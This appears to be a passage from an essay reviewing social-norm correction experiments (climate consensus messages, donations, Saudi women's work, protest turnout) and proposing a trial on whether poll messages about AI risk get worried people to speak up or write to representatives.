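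Even this small effect may not be real, because the 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from −0.02 to 0.11. Geiger and colleagues call the evidence moderate because a positive effect was about six times as probable as a negative one, but that ratio doesn't compare a positive effect with no effect. They also found very strong evidence that the message didn't affect people's willingness to change how they lived, their support for government action, or their confidence that their country's citizens could prevent harm together.

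One possible reason is that people didn't fully believe the 88% figure in the message. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, believers who saw the message put the consensus at 73% on average, compared with 64% among those who didn't, so the message closed less than half of the gap. Believers also underestimated the consensus less than the public as a whole did, by 14.5 points in Brazil and not at all in Indonesia. And they already rated their willingness to speak up at 5.4 out of 7, which didn't leave much room for an increase.

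Geiger and colleagues argue that a small effect could still matter because it may amplify itself, as each conversation shows more people that the view is common. This would happen only if conversations raised people's estimates faster than forgetting lowered them. In the invented group of 100 worried and unworried people described earlier, forgetting lowered estimates faster than conversations raised them.

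They also cite a trial in 63 countries, led by Madalina Vlasceanu, which included a message about public agreement that climate change is a global emergency. The message had no effect on the climate-friendly outcomes it didn't mention.

People seem to remember a correction for at least two weeks. Barnfield and colleagues, who criticised Geiger and Swim for misinforming participants, surveyed 2,801 people in Germany twice in 2021 and showed some of them accurate figures on support for climate action. According to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action*, those who had guessed too low raised their estimates and still held the higher ones two weeks later. But their own beliefs, policy preferences and intentions to change their behavior stayed the same. At first they thought climate policies were slightly more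 feasible, but this effect had faded by the second survey.

Germans were already fairly accurate on average, so the trial had few large errors to correct. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on correction mixed and say correction tends to work best where people's errors are large. Nobody knows yet whether people make large errors about others' views on AI.

### Donations to fight climate change

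Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) got better results in an experiment with money, described in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. In April 2021 they divided about 6,000 US adults into three groups. They told one group that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming and another that 79% think Americans should try. The control group was told neither figure. Each participant then split $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions.

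The control group gave $249 on average. The 62% message raised this by $12 (about 5%) and the 79% message by $16 (about 6%). Based on the spread of donations in an earlier wave of the survey, the larger effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation. People's estimates of how many Americans take or approve of specific actions, such as avoiding flights, also rose by 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations. The 62% message raised support for climate policies by 0.09 standard deviations.

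Most of the increase in donations came from people who had guessed too low. The messages raised their donations by $15 and $19. Donations from everyone else rose by about $5, which could be due to chance. This suggests that people gave more because the messages corrected their guesses, and not just because the messages mentioned climate change, although the difference between low guessers and everyone else could also be due to chance.

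The donation choice involved real money, but the stakes were small. Andre and colleagues carried out the decisions of only 25 randomly selected participants, so the $450 was worth less than $2 to each person on average. The choice was also anonymous, so the trial did not directly test speaking in front of others. The questionnaire asked about joining protests and contacting government officials, but Andre and colleagues mention only donations and policy support in their summary of the findings.

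Their results also don't fit well with the idea of a silent majority. If people who care about the climate hold back because they feel alone, the message should have moved them most. Instead, the 62% message raised donations by $24 among people who were *not* worried about global warming, and by $39 among those who didn't think humans caused it. It had no statistically significant effect on worried people, even though roughly three quarters of those in the control group could have given at least $25 more before reaching the maximum. The 79% message showed smaller differences between these groups. Andre and colleagues suggest that skeptics were surprised to find themselves in the minority. If so, the message worked partly by getting people to conform to a view they didn't hold, and an AI message might likewise recruit unworried people without making worried people more willing to speak.

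Later surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, published in 2026, found no such gain in donations. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, reports that the five surveys included more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In two of them, some participants read that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, some read that 4% had actually done so, and the rest read neither figure. All of them could then donate, and neither message clearly changed how many did.

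Accounts differ on whether the 68% message increased people's stated willingness to donate. Milligan writes that it did, while the University of Erfurt, where Tiede works, says that correcting misperceptions did not. Stated willingness is a poor measure of behavior here. In the first of the five surveys, 37% said they would donate, but 4% did when given the chance.

With so few donors, Tiede and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a 50% increase in donors, from 4% to 6%, takes about 1,860 people per group. Even if all of the roughly 5,000 participants had been in this experiment, each of the three groups would have had fewer than 1,700.

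### Saudi men and their wives' jobs

The largest effects come from *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a trial in Riyadh with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. They attended in sessions of 30 men from the same area, and each man knew about half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many in their session would agree.

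The researchers told half of the men the true number for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who were told the number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of those who weren't. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, whose sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33%.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. Those who had received the information still believed that more of their neighbors supported women's work. About 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and about 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The trial was too small to show whether more wives were employed. These later figures come from the husbands' own reports.

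Unlike the climate skeptics, men who already held the majority view responded. The estimated effect was the same when the researchers included only men who themselves supported women working. To check whether men were exaggerating their support, the researchers also ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers, in a national online sample. It put support at 80%, compared with 82% from direct questions.

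A second trial tested how people looking for work responded to a published figure. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in malls for 20% more pay. A random group first read that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. In that group, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the other women, and 26% turned up to do that job, compared with 15%. Because the message reported what men thought rather than how many women wanted such a job, it worked by reducing the disapproval the women expected.

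Several differences could explain why these effects were so much larger than those in the climate trials. The men learned the views of people they would meet again. The message was about the behavior the researchers measured, whereas people can agree that humans cause climate change without donating. A family also keeps the wages from a new job, while the benefits of a climate donation go almost entirely to other people. A national poll on AI would mostly report the views of strangers, and the benefits of acting on AI risk would also go mostly to others. A poll of one company's staff could tell people the views of colleagues they will meet again.

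Not talking about the subject probably contributed to the men's mistake. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives, and those men made far larger errors than men who discussed it often. But the trials measured job applications and did not track conversations.

### Whether people hide a view or change it

Another experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues comes closer to self-silencing. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied whether Donald Trump's popularity made people more willing to express xenophobic views publicly. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change*, they surveyed people in states that Trump seemed almost certain to win in the two weeks before the 2016 election. They offered participants money to authorize a donation to an anti-immigration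 group.

Some participants expected their choice to be anonymous, and others expected the surveyor to see it. An earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), reports that people were significantly less likely to accept when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. The gap between public and private choices disappeared when participants came to think Trump was more popular, either because the researchers gave them information or because he had since won.

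This comparison helps show whether the message changed people's views or made them more willing to reveal views they already held. If it had only persuaded people, it would have raised private acceptance as well, and the gap could have remained. Instead it affected the part of their behavior that depended on being seen. None of the climate trials made this comparison, so when their participants did respond, it is unclear whether they had been hiding their views.

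Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin also checked whether people were right to expect less disapproval. In a second experiment, participants decided how to share money with someone whose political view they disagreed with. They judged the person less harshly for expressing the view in public if most people around that person held it. The view's popularity made no difference when the person held it in private. The American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020) describes an online experiment with 1,600 people as part of this work.

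The participants' only audience was a surveyor, however, and they learned about a candidate's popularity, not about how many people opposed immigration. An election result is also common knowledge, unlike a figure on a survey page. Xenophobia carried a heavy stigma too, and if people don't hide their fear of AI, a message can't close a gap between their public and private behavior. The experiment is also a reason not to assume that this kind of correction is good in itself, since it works just as well for views that people had good reason to keep to themselves.

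### When other people's support replaces action

Learning that others share your view can also be a reason to stay at home. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, and about 1,200 completed the study. Students reported whether they planned to march and guessed how many others planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group the true share of surveyed students who planned to go. Afterward, everyone reported whether they had gone.

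Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had guessed became less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer people planned to march became more likely to go. The models by Granovetter and Kuran assume the opposite, that each additional participant makes it easier for the next to join.

Economists describe the difference in terms of complements and substitutes. Suppose a person expects *n* others to act. She acts too if her benefit from doing so, *b*(*n*), is greater than her cost, *c*(*n*), which includes embarrassment and danger. If *b*(*n*) − *c*(*n*) rises with *n*, actions are complements, and hearing that more people will act encourages her. If it falls, they are substitutes, and the same news discourages her.

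Expecting more people to act can give someone more or less reason to act herself, depending on the numbers. Suppose a congressional office takes up an issue once it has received 50 letters. Someone who expects 5 letters from others has little reason to write, because hers would be only the sixth. She has more reason if she expects 49, because her letter would be decisive. If she expects 500, the office would take up the issue without her letter, so she again has little reason to write unless she enjoys it or feels obliged to.

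A public-consensus message tells people how many others share a view, which is different from how many act on it. Hearing that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival could make a person less embarrassed about writing to her representative. It could also lead her to conclude that plenty of people must be writing already, so her own letter would matter less. Whether the message makes her more likely to write depends on which effect is larger. The Hong Kong students learned about other people's plans to march, so they could hardly avoid concluding that enough others would act without them.

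In Riyadh, other men's wives could not take jobs on behalf of a man's own family, so nothing offset the encouragement he got from learning other men's views. With climate donations, learning that others support the cause could raise or lower giving. Powdthavee and Geiger point to research on conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more readily to a shared cause if they think others are contributing, but someone who thinks the cause is well funded may decide to keep her money.

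Mentioning AI at lunch is probably more like the Riyadh case. An office worker can't rely on strangers to tell her colleagues what she thinks, and she risks less embarrassment if more of those colleagues agree with her. Attending a demonstration is closer to the Hong Kong case. So an experiment on whether correction gets people to talk wouldn't show whether it gets them to march, or vice versa.

Campus drinking campaigns failed for different reasons, since one student's moderation doesn't replace another's. After the Princeton research, many American colleges put up posters about how little their students really drank. In *Perception and Reality*, Wechsler and colleagues (2003) compared 37 colleges that ran such campaigns with 61 that didn't. At the colleges with campaigns, drinking didn't fall on any measure and rose on some. The comparison wasn't randomized, and colleges with worsening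 problems may have been more likely to start campaigns. But Foxcroft and colleagues (2015) pooled about 70 randomized trials in a Cochrane review and also concluded that the effects were too small to matter in practice.

Schroeder and Prentice's students did report drinking less, but they had discussed as a group how they misjudged each other. A student who reads a poster alone may not believe it, and can't tell whether her friends do. She may also compare herself with those friends rather than with the average student. Someone who sees only a headline about an AI poll is in much the same position.

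### What each trial changed

The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured. "Up" means higher than in a comparison group that didn't receive the message.

| Participants | Estimates of others' views or plans | Stated attitudes and intentions | Speech or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate believers in 11 countries | Up about 11 points in the Brazilian follow-up, after adjusting for earlier guesses | Willingness to speak up 0.05 standard deviations, possibly zero | Not measured |
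| German panel on climate | Up for two weeks among those who had guessed low | No lasting change | Not measured |
| US adults, climate charity | Up 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations | Policy support up 0.09 standard deviations after the 62% message | Donations up $12 or $16, from $249 |
| German and US adults, WWF | Not reported | Accounts conflict | No clear change in donations |
| Saudi husbands | Up for at least three months | More willing to sign wives up for driving lessons | App sign-ups up from 23% to 32% |
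| Saudi women seeking work | Not reported | Choice of outside job up from 18% to 33% | Turning up for it up from 15% to 26% |
| People in states Trump was expected to win | Trump seen as more popular | Not reported | Public choices came to match private ones |
| Hong Kong students | Moved toward the true figure | Not reported | Self-reported turnout moved the opposite way |

Corrections change people's estimates fairly reliably, but their effects on other outcomes range from large gains to a reversal. None of these researchers observed whether people brought a subject up in ordinary conversation. The closest measure to observed speech is the donation that participants thought a surveyor would see.

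### A trial on fear of AI

A trial on AI could start by asking US adults how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival, and how many others they think are concerned. Researchers would then show a random half of them a recent poll result on this concern, and the other half a poll result on an unrelated subject, so that both groups read a percentage. Everyone could then write to their representative about AI through a form on the same page, and the researchers would count the messages sent.

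The number of people needed depends on the effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For two equal groups, it is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share who write without the message and *p*₂ the share who write with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting an effect that does exist at 80%. If 10% would write anyway and the message raises this to 13%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 people.

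Participants should already be worried, because the claim is that worried people keep quiet. If 73% of adults say they are concerned, researchers would have to screen about 4,850 to find 3,540 for the two groups. Only participants who underestimate how many others are worried have anything to correct, so if they make up two thirds of the sample, a 3-point rise overall means a 4.5-point rise among them.

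A 3-point rise may be optimistic. It amounts to a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, three times the effect Geiger and colleagues found on willingness to speak about climate change. An effect as small as theirs would raise the share from 10% to only about 10.9%, and detecting it would take about 18,000 people per group. Detecting an effect as large as the one on Saudi husbands would take fewer than 400 per group. If a trial with 1,770 per group found no effect, a large effect would be unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

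Researchers who screen people for worry about AI should keep the unworried ones in the study and show half of them the message too. If unworried people start writing letters about the dangers of AI, the message is persuading them or getting them to conform, as it may have done with the climate skeptics. Their letters wouldn't be evidence that pluralistic ignorance had kept anyone quiet.

Adding the private and public conditions from the Trump experiment would give a sharper test. Researchers could tell half of each group that their letter would appear on a public website under their name, and the other half that only the representative's office would see it. If people had been hiding their fear, the poll should increase public letters more than private ones. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two increases would take about four times as many people in total, or roughly 14,000.

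Researchers could also study something closer to a lunch conversation than a letter to a politician. They could put worried participants in online groups of four, ask them to talk about the week's news, and record whether anybody raises AI catastrophe. In some groups each member would see the poll privately, and in others all four would see it together and know that the others had seen it. Comparing the two kinds of group would test whether common knowledge matters, as it did for the three colleagues who received private emails. Vlasceanu made a similar suggestion about climate change when she told Milligan that people may need to experience a norm directly instead of hearing about it.

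Members of a group influence each other, so four people in one group provide less information than four people studied separately. If the correlation between group members' behavior is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.3, so each condition would need about 2,300 people to detect the same rise from 10% to 13%.

Researchers could tell another group how many participants had already written letters. Comparing this group with the one that saw the poll would help show whether worried people are waiting for others to worry too or for others to speak up. If people wrote fewer letters after learning that many others had written, they would be treating others' letters as a substitute for their own, as people did with marching in Hong Kong.

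### Which poll figure to quote

Researchers must tell participants no more than the poll's question supports. They could truthfully write that 73% of Americans in a September 2026 poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but not that 73% are very worried or expect AI to kill everyone.

An inflated figure would also spoil the result, because if it got people to write, nobody would know whether the true figure would have done the same. Geiger and colleagues note that many earlier trials invented their figures, which may have made this kind of message look more effective than it is. Participants may also check the claim, and those who discover that a majority "expecting extinction" doesn't exist have a reason to distrust the next poll they see.

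The question that people guess about has to match the poll too, or researchers may end up correcting underestimates that nobody made.

Another group could see the October 2026 result that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. Someone who sees a high risk and thinks only 15% of people agree would learn that about twice as many do, but that she is still in the minority. If she then wrote to her representative, that would suggest that people will act when they have more support than they expected, even without a majority. If the 73% message worked and this one didn't, being in the majority would seem to matter.

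The poll that a message quotes should also fit the action it is meant to encourage. Geiger and colleagues suspect that their message failed on most outcomes partly because it was about what people believe, while the outcomes were about what they would do. For letters that ask for regulation, researchers could instead quote the October poll in which about eight in ten adults called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That might produce more letters, but it would test whether people underestimate support for regulation, and people could underestimate that support without feeling alone in their fear.

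Finally, the figure has to be recent. Andre and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in March 2021 and quoted the results to the next sample in April. The 11-country trial used two-year-old figures, which was probably safe because opinion on the cause of climate change is fairly settled. Opinion on AI is less settled, especially after 2026, so a trial on AI should begin with its own poll.
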